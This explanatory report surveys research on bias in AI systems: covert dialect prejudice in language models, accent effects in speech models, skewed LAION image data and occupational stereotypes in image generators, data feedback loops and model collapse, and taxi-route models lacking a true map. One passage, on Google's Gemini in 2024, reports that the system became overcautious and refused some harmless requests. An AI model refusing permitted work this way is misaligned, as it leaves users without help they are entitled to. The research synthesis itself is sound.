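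The pairs are not perfectly matched. In one, "I'm finna go to sleep", which means "I'm about to go to sleep", becomes "I am finally going to sleep". Another replaces a form of the N-word with "a guy". Hofmann and colleagues therefore also tested single grammatical features in short constructed phrases, which match much more closely. They also ran the main tests on 2,000 unpaired tweets from each dialect, because people who speak differently often talk about different things. The results were broadly similar.

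### Stereotypes from 1933 to 2012

The adjectives come from a series of studies that began at Princeton in 1933. Participants received a list of 84 traits and chose the five that best described a named group. Researchers repeated the exercise in 1951, 1969 and 2012, and the answers about African Americans became more favourable over time.

Hofmann and colleagues compared these answers with those of 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All 12 are now outdated. For the overt test, the prompt used the word "Black" instead of quoting a tweet.

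| Who answered | What they responded to | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1933 | The group's name | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | The group's name | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | The group's name | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive |
| GPT-2 | The dialect | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
| GPT-4 | The group's name | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
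| GPT-4 | The dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

To measure agreement, the team scored how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.16. GPT-3.5's reactions to the dialect scored 0.47 against the answers from 1933 and 0.23 against those from 2012. The score fell in the same way for GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, and no model's agreement with 2012 was distinguishable from chance. (OpenAI's restrictions on access to GPT-4's probabilities ruled it out of this comparison.)

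Hofmann and colleagues also conclude that the models' dialect-triggered, covert stereotypes are more negative than any recorded from people. That comparison is weaker. The participants picked traits they thought typical of a group, while q ranks traits by how much the dialect raises their probability. People also know which answers are acceptable on a questionnaire, and psychologists dispute how far the later answers reflect a real change in attitudes. A fairer comparison would have given people the same tweets.

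### What human feedback changed

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only models in the study post-trained with human feedback, which favours the kinds of answers people rate highly. For both models, the top five adjectives were all positive when the prompt referred to Black people and all negative when it contained African American English.

A comparison with GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, suggests that this training caused the split between overt and covert stereotypes. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the overt stereotypes rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of the covert stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback teaches models to conceal racism. A more mundane explanation is that raters can mark down an insult to Black people but have nothing to compare a reply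 with when they see only one reply to one message, so the training contains little that would weaken the dialect association.

Some feedback may even work against the dialect. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested such reward models and found that they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream white English even when the user wrote in African American English. Feedback also does not guarantee positive overt stereotypes. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same probing method on models trained with feedback, and all of them had unfavourable associations with African Americans in the overt test too.

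Larger models also showed the prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues measured stereotype strength as the average q of the adjectives from 1933 minus the average q of the rest. It was 0.005 in the smallest T5 and 0.113 in the largest. In GPT-2, it was nearly the same (0.087 and 0.089) in two versions, one 13 times the size of the other, so the evidence that scale makes the prejudice worse is mixed.

### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

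The team then gave the models a tweet and a prompt about its writer's occupation. The models associated African American English less than Standardized American English with almost every job. The association was weakest for jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and strongest for cook, soldier and guard. Across the 65 occupations with survey ratings of prestige, those more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have lower prestige, and the association accounted for 19% of the variation in prestige. This link was weak and not statistically significant in GPT-3.5, which strongly associated the dialect with music and entertainment. In the smallest T5 model, the link was reversed but also not significant.

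In the trials, the prompt described a person accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and had the model choose between "acquitted" and "convicted". In a second prompt, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between "life" and "death".

| Model | Convicted, dialect | Convicted, standard | Death, dialect | Death, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
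| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The overall gaps are 6.6 percentage points for convictions and 4.9 for death sentences. Two of the smaller models reversed the pattern for death sentences. One version of T5 chose death for 11.1% of the dialect tweets and 16.5% of the standard ones, and the smaller RoBERTa chose it for 24.6% and 28.8%, respectively.

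The differences between the figures in this table are more informative than the figures themselves. Some models favour the word "convicted" whatever the prompt contains, so the team divided the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted" by their probabilities in a prompt without a tweet, and counted the word with the higher result as the verdict. A conviction here means that the tweet shifted the model towards "convicted" relative to "acquitted".

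### Is it really the dialect?

To test whether the models react badly to any unusual English, Hofmann and colleagues added random errors to the standard English tweets, changing about a quarter of the words. The errors made the text much harder for the models to predict than the dialect did, yet stereotype strength was 0.048, compared with 0.097 for African American English. That is still high for random noise, which the team attributes to some of the errors resembling the dialect, for instance by dropping "is". An invented error that is not part of the dialect, "he am going", had no effect.

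The models' prejudice does not seem to apply equally to all dialects. On a set of short stories in several dialect versions, the average score was 0.029 for African American English, 0.015 for Appalachian English and 0.006 for Indian English, with the last indistinguishable from zero. The pattern varied by model. In RoBERTa, Indian English (0.046) scored nearly as high as African American English (0.053).

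The tests of single features are better evidence. All eight features had an effect on average. The habitual "be" had the strongest and the missing ending in "she sing" the weakest. Sentences with three or more features evoked stereotypes more than twice as strongly as sentences with one. So the dialect itself matters, though models may well treat other dialects similarly. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model it tested, and the models' decisions followed the same pattern.

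Models that penalise African American English may be responding to race or to low prestige, which coincide in that dialect. To separate the two, an experiment by Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji at Dalhousie University adds standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Models should penalise both Nigerian varieties if only race matters, but only Nigerian Pidgin if only prestige does. *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) describes how ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, responded to the same sentences in four varieties and described the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that the experiment used 260 groups of sentences and produced over half a million scores, and that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

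### Newer models

The basic result holds for models released well after GPT-4. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. Researchers and companies increasingly use models this way to label text for tone, toxicity or suitability for a job. He wrote 35 texts in both dialects. The models answered "yes" less often for the African American English versions, by 77 percentage points when asked whether the tone was professional, 69 points when asked whether the writer was educated, and 31 points when asked whether to hire the person. All 19 models showed a gap on professional tone, and 16 rated writers of African American English less intelligent.

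The gap in judgments of professionalism could be close to a matter of definition, since "professional" partly means "in standard English". This objection is weaker for judgments of intelligence and hiring. Törnberg answers that African American English is as rule-governed as any other dialect and that nothing in it justifies the penalty.

When names instead of dialect signaled race, the hiring result reversed. In otherwise identical texts, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected for the bias auditors most often look for. But the same names lowered ratings for self-discipline by 6 points. The sizes of the dialect and name gaps are not directly comparable, because a name is one word in a text while dialect features appear throughout it.

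Models can penalise African American English more when they compare people directly. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets and had three models rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first separately and then with both versions in one prompt. Effect size was the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. In separate ratings, the effect for "articulate" was 0.59 to 0.69 in favour of standard English, while the effect for "determined" was below 0.2. When the pairs were rated side by side, DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average, and most of the effects for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini also grew. Other versions of Llama showed smaller effects in direct comparison than Llama 3.1 8B did.

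Kondapally and colleagues also found that labeling the dialect in the prompt often widened the gaps in side-by-side comparisons, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. But the two tests differ because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, which post-training has taught models to treat with care, while Kondapally and colleagues named a way of writing. When the models rated tweets one at a time, labels reduced the bias in two of the three models.

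To reduce the bias, the team trained Llama to give the dialect version of each tweet the same score it had given the standard version. In separate ratings, this narrowed the gap for about half the traits and widened it for others.

### Turning the dialect into standard English

Models also tend to switch from the dialect to standard English. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 defaulted to standard varieties when they answered native speakers of ten kinds of English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six newer open-weight models on 17,479 tweets. It split each tweet in two and offered the model a dialect ending and a standard one. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

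Across the whole collection, all six models assigned higher probability to standard endings, even after a dialect opening. When the researchers asked the models directly which ending fitted better, their choices varied more. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time and Gemma-3 chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 was near 50% whatever the opening. Gemma-3 may not be an exception, because it chose the dialect ending only 42.9% of the time on a separate sample of 2,000 pairs.

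The same work describes a remedy that needs no retraining. The researchers recorded the models' internal states for paired tweets and subtracted the average state for standard English from the average for the dialect. Adding a little of this difference at four layers while a model runs makes it more likely to match the user's dialect. The adjusted models picked a dialect ending for 50% to 66% of dialect openings, a rise of 18 to 24 percentage points, and their handling of standard English barely changed. Three native speakers compared the continuations without knowing which were adjusted, and judged the adjusted ones the better match in 73% of cases. Nobody has shown that this also removes the stereotypes about the speaker. Users also may not always want a model to match their dialect, and the researchers cite work in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses it.

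### Accents

A speech system may mishear a speaker's words, or it may hear every word correctly and still rate the speaker lower. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reports that the leading transcription systems get Black speakers' words wrong much more often than white speakers' words. Schlosser's *Accent bias* (2026) reported in November on a University of Washington study of models from Google and OpenAI in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers. Everyone read the same script, so differences in what people said can't explain the gap, but mishearing could still have contributed.

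Other studies find much less bias. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model ranked speech models' replies to speakers with six accents. The rankings did not differ significantly between mainstream American English and any other accent. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a Voxtral model's accuracy on one set of questions ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options changed accuracy by up to 5 points, more than changing the accent did.

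An accent can even improve a model's score. *MMA-ASIA* (2025) asked questions about particular Asian countries in synthetic speech, and the model Qwen scored 2.8% higher with an Indonesian accent and 3.6% higher with a Japanese one than with standard English. The researchers attribute this to the accent hinting at the country. The effect of an accent therefore depends a good deal on the task. *VIBE* (2026), which used recordings of real speakers, found the largest accent effects when models gave advice and the smallest when they reviewed job candidates.

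### Who gets into the corpus

The usual explanation for all this is the training text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a huge corpus is not therefore a representative one. (A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a system that strings words together by likelihood, without reference to meaning.) The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

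1. Access to the internet is uneven, so young people and people in rich countries write more of what is on it.
2. Corpora draw on particular sites. OpenAI built GPT-2's from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29.
3. Harassment and uneven moderation drive some people away from those sites.
4. Filters then remove text by rules that affect some groups more than others.
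5. Collecting more text in the same way repeats all these selections, so size does not guarantee diversity.

A second argument is that a model may keep older attitudes in circulation after society has moved on, which Bender and colleagues call "value-lock". Social movements change how people talk about groups, but a corpus stays fixed once it is collected, and retraining a large model is expensive.

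The first argument applies ordinary sampling theory, in which a bigger sample reduces random error but not the error from asking the wrong people. It doesn't establish whether the selections are large enough to matter, which is an empirical question. An audit of the C4 corpus, which Google had used to train T5, partly answers it. C4's makers had removed every web page containing any word from a list of about 400, most of them sexual or obscene. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Jesse Dodge, Maarten Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model and checked what the filter had removed.

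| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the word filter | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other English | 7.2% | about 2% |

This supports the fourth premise. However, the figures in the table imply that African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the filter, or one page in 900. Most of the scarcity arose before filtering, from who writes web pages and in what style. The premises do not mention that people who speak the dialect at home often write in standard English. The estimates are rough because the dialect model was trained on tweets and may misjudge other kinds of text.

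Adding more dialect text to the training data would not necessarily reduce prejudice. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the web contains "Mock Ebonics", in which outsiders parody the dialect, and a looser filter would let in more of it. Removing sources from the training data had inconsistent effects on the stereotype scores in the previous section. The larger models in Hofmann and colleagues' study were better at predicting text in the dialect but no less prejudiced about its speakers. Yoav Goldberg, one of the critics of debiased word vectors, replied to Bender and colleagues in 2021 that their objections apply to small models as much as to large ones, and that there are good reasons to want a model of language that reflects how people actually use it.

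The argument that fixed datasets lock in the values of an earlier time (value-lock) fits the evidence less well. The models echo stereotypes from 1933, but most web text is only a few decades old, so they probably learned these associations from people who were still expressing them recently. A fresh crawl of the web would not fix that. Post-training, meanwhile, changed overt stereotypes a great deal without a new corpus.

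### From hypothetical decisions to real ones

The trial experiment shows that dialect alone changes which outcome a model favours when the content is held nearly constant. This causal finding about the model is enough to show that leaving race out of the prompt does not prevent it from affecting the result. The experiment does not reproduce a real trial, since courts do not sentence people on the basis of tweets, and the tweets used had nothing to do with crime.

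The study does not measure the size of the effect in any real system. A case file or an application contains far more information than one sentence, which could outweigh the influence of dialect. Few applicants would write a cover letter the way they tweet. However, the side-by-side experiment suggests that a system that ranks people against each other may show larger gaps than one that scores them individually. Harm is most likely where people don't choose their words for an official reader. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* gives the example of an employer who has a model scan a candidate's social media posts. Recorded interviews are another example, while résumés mostly signal race in ways other than dialect.

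Housing research shows how to close the gap between the two kinds of evidence. In the late 1990s, as Smith's interview recounts, researchers phoned real landlords about advertised apartments, speaking in standard, African American and Chicano English. In those and later audits, callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income. An equivalent study of a deployed language model would send matched enquiries to a rental service that uses one and count who gets a viewing.

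## Image generators trained on web pictures

An image generator produces a picture to match a written prompt. It learns from a large, fixed collection of web pictures and their captions, which are mostly alt text, the descriptions that web pages attach to images. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model learns to remove it using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the prompt. If most training pictures captioned "nurse" show women, the model lowers its average error by turning noise into a woman for that caption, and the finished model will mostly draw women when prompted with "nurse".

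The model receives the prompt as a vector from a separate text network. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator released in 2022, takes its text network from CLIP, a type of model trained to give each web picture and its caption similar vectors. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared prompts that mention no gender with feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts, and concluded that the gender bias starts in these text vectors, before the model draws anything. The pattern was the same in three versions of Stable Diffusion, which use two different text networks between them.

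### The LAION collections

Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion links to web pictures with their captions. The nonprofit LAION compiled this list and an earlier, smaller one, LAION-400M, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Outsiders know little about the data behind OpenAI's generator DALL-E, so research on how training pictures affect outputs mostly uses LAION's datasets.

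*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), an early audit of LAION-400M, found pornography, depictions of rape, ethnic slurs and malign stereotypes. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) then checked whether a larger collection dilutes such material, using a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger collection, though below 1% in both. This fits the argument that a bigger corpus is not automatically better, but size may not be the cause, because LAION had also loosened its filter, lowering the required similarity between picture and caption from 0.30 to 0.28.

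The most complete audit, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in the pictures. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women. More than half showed no clear sign of race, and about 28% appeared to be white, four times as many as in the next largest group. In pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime, people who looked Middle Eastern made up about three times their usual share. Black people's share was 51% higher than usual and white people's was 22% lower.

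Men's share was also higher, by 57%, so the associations do not always disadvantage the less powerful group. A crime word in a caption may refer to a victim, a police officer or a war, so these counts don't show that the captions describe anyone pictured as a criminal. The race labels are also uncertain, because the software agreed with human raters only moderately, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

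In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B linked to 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION (2023) pointed out that its datasets contain only links, but it took both collections down. In August 2024, after working with child-protection organisations, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION deleted 2,236 links, far too few to affect what a model learns about nurses or engineers.

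Paullada and colleagues recount that audits had already led to the removal of much of ImageNet and all of another collection, TinyImages. But withdrawing a dataset does not affect existing copies or the models trained on it. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, used pictures they had downloaded in 2022. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, also wanted the "tainted models" withdrawn. Runway removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, only in the week that LAION released the cleaned dataset.

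### Occupations in early generators

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by an occupation, and made 100 pictures for each of ten occupations. By their measure, 99% of the software developers in the pictures were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States, and every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. Some results can't be explained as exaggerations of the real workforce. American cooks are more often white than chefs are, yet most of the model's cooks were non-white and most of its chefs were white, which fits the relative prestige of the two jobs better than their actual demographics.

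Their measure compared each picture's CLIP vector with the average vectors for photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race. This forces every face into one of two genders and one of three races. CLIP also has biases, and may place an ambiguous face closer to "white" if the rest of the picture suggests a software developer.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tested three systems (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, and DALL-E 2) on 146 occupations, using the prompt "Photo portrait of a" followed by the name of the job. They made 210 pictures of laboratory technicians, for example, with each system. They did not want to assign a gender or race to people who don't exist, so they first made 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and had a program sort these into 24 clusters by appearance. They then counted the occupation pictures that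 resembled clusters whose prompts often included the word "woman" or "Black". The table ranks the occupations by their real share of women or of Black workers and divides them into fifths.

| Fifth of occupations | Women: US workers | Women: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Women: DALL-E 2 | Black: US workers | Black: Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Black: DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest share | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
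| Second | 26.5% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Middle | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| Fourth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 21.6% | 14.4% | 11.2% | 5.3% |
| Highest share | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% | 22.1% | 16.8% | 4.5% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated close to the real share of women for the most male and most female occupations, but well below the real share for those in between. Bianchi and colleagues reported a stronger bias in the same model, probably because their ten occupations included several with well-known imbalances. The percentages are rough because a cluster can mix people of different descriptions.

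DALL-E 2 showed the fewest women in every fifth of the occupations, and its share of Black people hardly changed with the occupation. Bianchi and colleagues had instead found a range of skin tones and genders in DALL-E's pictures of occupations, which they credited to OpenAI's safeguards. The results may disagree because OpenAI was altering prompts or changing the model from one day to the next, but Luccioni and colleagues had no way to check. All three systems are now outdated. Luccioni and colleagues also tested 11 generators other developers had built on Stable Diffusion, and the diversity of their pictures varied with how each developer had retrained the model.

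Counting people by gender and race misses part of the bias. *GLEaN* (2026) reports that the bias extends to a picture's setting and the emotions it conveys, and found pictures of dolls and sexualised costumes among the LAION examples for nurses. When Bianchi and colleagues asked a model for an American, an Ethiopian and an Iraqi man with his car, the American's car was new and shiny while the other two were in bad condition. They also asked for a front door without naming a place, and 99% of the results were closer to the doors the model generated for North America than to those it generated for Asia or Africa.

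### Copying a bias or amplifying it

A generator's pictures can differ from the world because the training pictures do, or because the model exaggerates what is in them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, separated the two by comparing Stable Diffusion's outputs with LAION. They counted an occupation's bias as amplified if the share of women in the outputs was further from 50% than the share in the training pictures:

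amplification = |output share − 50| − |training share − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures with "engineer" in the caption, but in only 10% of the generated pictures of engineers. The training share is 25 percentage points below an even split and the generated share is 40 points below, so the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points. If 15% of working engineers were women, the training pictures would overrepresent them and the generated pictures would underrepresent them.

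However, the test prompts deliberately left gender out, while captions often mention it, especially when it is unusual for the job, as in "male nurse". The captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training pictures but only 30% of the male ones.

| Engineers | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Workforce (assumed) | 15% |
| All training pictures | 25% |
| Training pictures whose captions state a gender | 40% |
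| Training pictures whose captions do not | 10% |
| Pictures generated from prompts without gender | 10% |

The model does not amplify gender bias when its output is compared with the training images whose captions are most like the prompt. In LAION, nine in ten images captioned "engineer" with no further description show a man, and the model reproduced that proportion.

The full experiment covered 62 occupations and four prompts, with 500 pictures for each combination. Amplification averaged 12.57 points at first. It fell to 8.66 when Seshadri and colleagues left out captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose the captions closest in wording to the prompts. When they used the training captions as prompts, it was 0.68.

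After both corrections, some amplification remained, and its size depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The average also excludes occupations whose outputs leaned the opposite way from the training pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much of the bias came from the CLIP text network, because the company has not published the pictures it used to train CLIP.

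A user who types "engineer" still gets images of men nine times out of ten, whatever the explanation, but the explanation affects the remedy. Adding pictures of female engineers to the training data would do little to change those results if every new caption said "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people type.

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and outputs on a larger scale, using thousands of words for social roles and traits. For each word, they compared the gender balance of the LAION-400M pictures with that of up to 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, which they chose because it was trained on LAION data. The training balance accounted for about 64% of the variation between words. They say this predicts 60–70% of the model's gender bias, but the figure does not measure how much bias the model added. If a model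 doubled every imbalance in its data, the training balance would still account for 100% of the variation. Their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people.

### Changing the data or the prompt

Developers who want more varied pictures can rebalance the training data by removing some pictures or giving others more weight, but this can make bias worse. Luccioni and colleagues note that this happened when DALL-E 2's developers tried to filter out explicit pictures, and the developers had to correct for it. One likely reason is that explicit pictures disproportionately show women, so the filter also removed many pictures of women.

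A cheaper method is for software to add a word such as "female" or "Black" to the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique for producing more diverse pictures, and many outsiders suspected that it worked this way. The method should work for gender, because Stable Diffusion matched the gender stated in a caption 98% of the time in tests by Seshadri and colleagues. Adding "female" to 40% of the prompts for engineers would raise the share of women from 10% to about 46% (0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 10%).

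Other stereotypes are harder to override. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", most of the faces still had dark skin, some with blue eyes. Asking for an African man and his mansion still produced a simple hut or a broken-down building. DALL-E's safeguards did not prevent similar failures. Its picture of "a disabled woman leading a meeting" showed her listening to someone else, while "a blonde woman leading a meeting" came out as requested. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

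Efforts to make generated images more diverse can also add diversity where it is out of place. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian, and American founding fathers as people of colour. Google soon stopped it from generating pictures of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become overcautious and refused some harmless requests. Like the models in earlier sections, the correction was brittle, since it worked for the prompts its developers had in mind, such as "a nurse", but failed on others.

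### When outputs become training data

People post generated pictures and text online, and these may end up in the next training dataset. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out when this feedback makes a bias grow. In each round of its setup, the dataset gains m examples labeled by people and k labeled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything collected so far.

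Whether a model amplifies the bias in its dataset depends on how it handles uncertain cases. Suppose a dataset has 300 pictures of hospital staff, 200 labeled "nurse" and 100 "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell the two apart. A model that always chooses the likeliest label will label the next 300 people nurses, and adding those pictures to the dataset raises the share of nurses from 67% to 83%. If the model picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, the share stays at about 67%.

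Let δ be the amount of bias that a model adds to whatever is in its training data, and b the total by which it eventually exceeds the original human labels. In the long run, a fraction k/(m + k) of the data comes from models and carries the extra bias b, so

b = δ + b × k/(m + k), which gives b = δ × (m + k)/m

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the bias cannot grow beyond this limit, provided that δ does not increase as the dataset grows. If models supply half of the new examples, the limit is 2δ. If they supply 80%, it is 5δ, and if they supply all of them, there is no limit.

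One of their experiments was stable. Half of all the pictures showed dogs, and a classifier labeled them with little added bias. After 90 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share labeled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Another experiment, which used a model that labels people and activities in photographs, was unstable. For a group of activities in which about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labeled 90% as women. That makes δ 20 points, so even the smaller limit, 2δ, would allow the share to reach 100%. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. For activities that mostly showed men, the share labeled as men rose.

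A third experiment used the language model GPT-2 to complete sentences. When it picked words at random according to their probabilities, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5%. When it searched for the most likely completion, the toxic share fell to 11.5%, so a loop can also reduce a harmful trait. But the text became repetitive, and the average number of quotation marks rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the formula's limit. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the search method, which does not guarantee that δ stays small.

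The theory assumes that the model does not affect which pictures people take, whereas in feedback loops through police records, past decisions influence what officials record next. This assumption fits image generators poorly, because they create the pictures and people write prompts differently from captions. Suppose LAION had 1,000 pictures of engineers, 25% of them women. Half the captions state the engineer's gender, and women make up 10% of the pictures in the other half. If people then posted 1,000 generated pictures captioned "engineer", also 10% women, women's share of the whole collection would fall to 17.5%. Their share among captions that state no gender would stay at 10%, so a new model should respond to "engineer" much as the old one did. Anyone who used the whole collection for another purpose would get a higher proportion of men than before.

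Training on model outputs can also destroy variety altogether, a process Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024 as model collapse. When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first, and eventually the outputs barely resemble the original data. Chance alone can cause such losses. If 2 out of 100 pictures of nurses show men, and a model reproduces that proportion as a 2% chance for each new picture, there is a 13% chance (0.98^100) that its next 100 pictures will include no men. A later model trained only on those pictures would have no examples of male nurses.

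Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that this assumes people throw the old data away. When they kept the original data and added each model's output to it, their models did not collapse. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error stays below a fixed limit instead of growing with every round. But keeping the original data does not stop a social bias from growing. Taori and Hashimoto kept all their original data and added new human labels in every round, and the share of people their model labeled as women still rose from 90% to at least 95%.

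## Models that predict routes and orbits without the right map or physics

A model can match its training data almost perfectly and still misrepresent the world behind the data. Researchers call a correct internal picture of that world a world model. *MetaOthello* (2026) gives a working definition of it as a learned representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. The hidden state behind a list of chess moves is the position of the pieces, and behind a list of a taxi's turns it is the taxi's location.

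Good predictions are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

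### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides to create routes on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. The team built three datasets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and 91 million random walks. They trained a separate network on each dataset, of the same type as a language model and with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

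All three models did very well by the usual measures. For starts and destinations that were not paired in training, they produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. A probe, which is a small separate model used to infer a fact from a network's internal numbers, identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

The new tests covered more than the next turn. If two routes lead to the same corner and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers had the model generate 30 continuations of one route and checked whether it also allowed them after the other, counting a turn as allowed if the model gave it a probability above 1%. The model failed if even one continuation was not allowed after the second route. For routes ending in different places, the researchers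 listed continuations that are legal from only one of the two places and counted how many of these differences appeared in the model's predictions.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Same place treated alike | Differences between places recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
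| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The random-walk model always treated the same place the same way when the researchers compared only the next turn, but its score fell to 50% when they compared longer continuations.

The pass mark is strict, and Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold is arbitrary. Two further experiments do not depend on that threshold. In one, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their drawing algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route made a turn that no real street allowed. On the resulting map, some streets passed over others, and some labeled "northwest" headed east. About 20% of these routes contained an error, so the team also put random errors into correct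 routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model did not just have a good map and make occasional random errors.

In the other experiment, the researchers forced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

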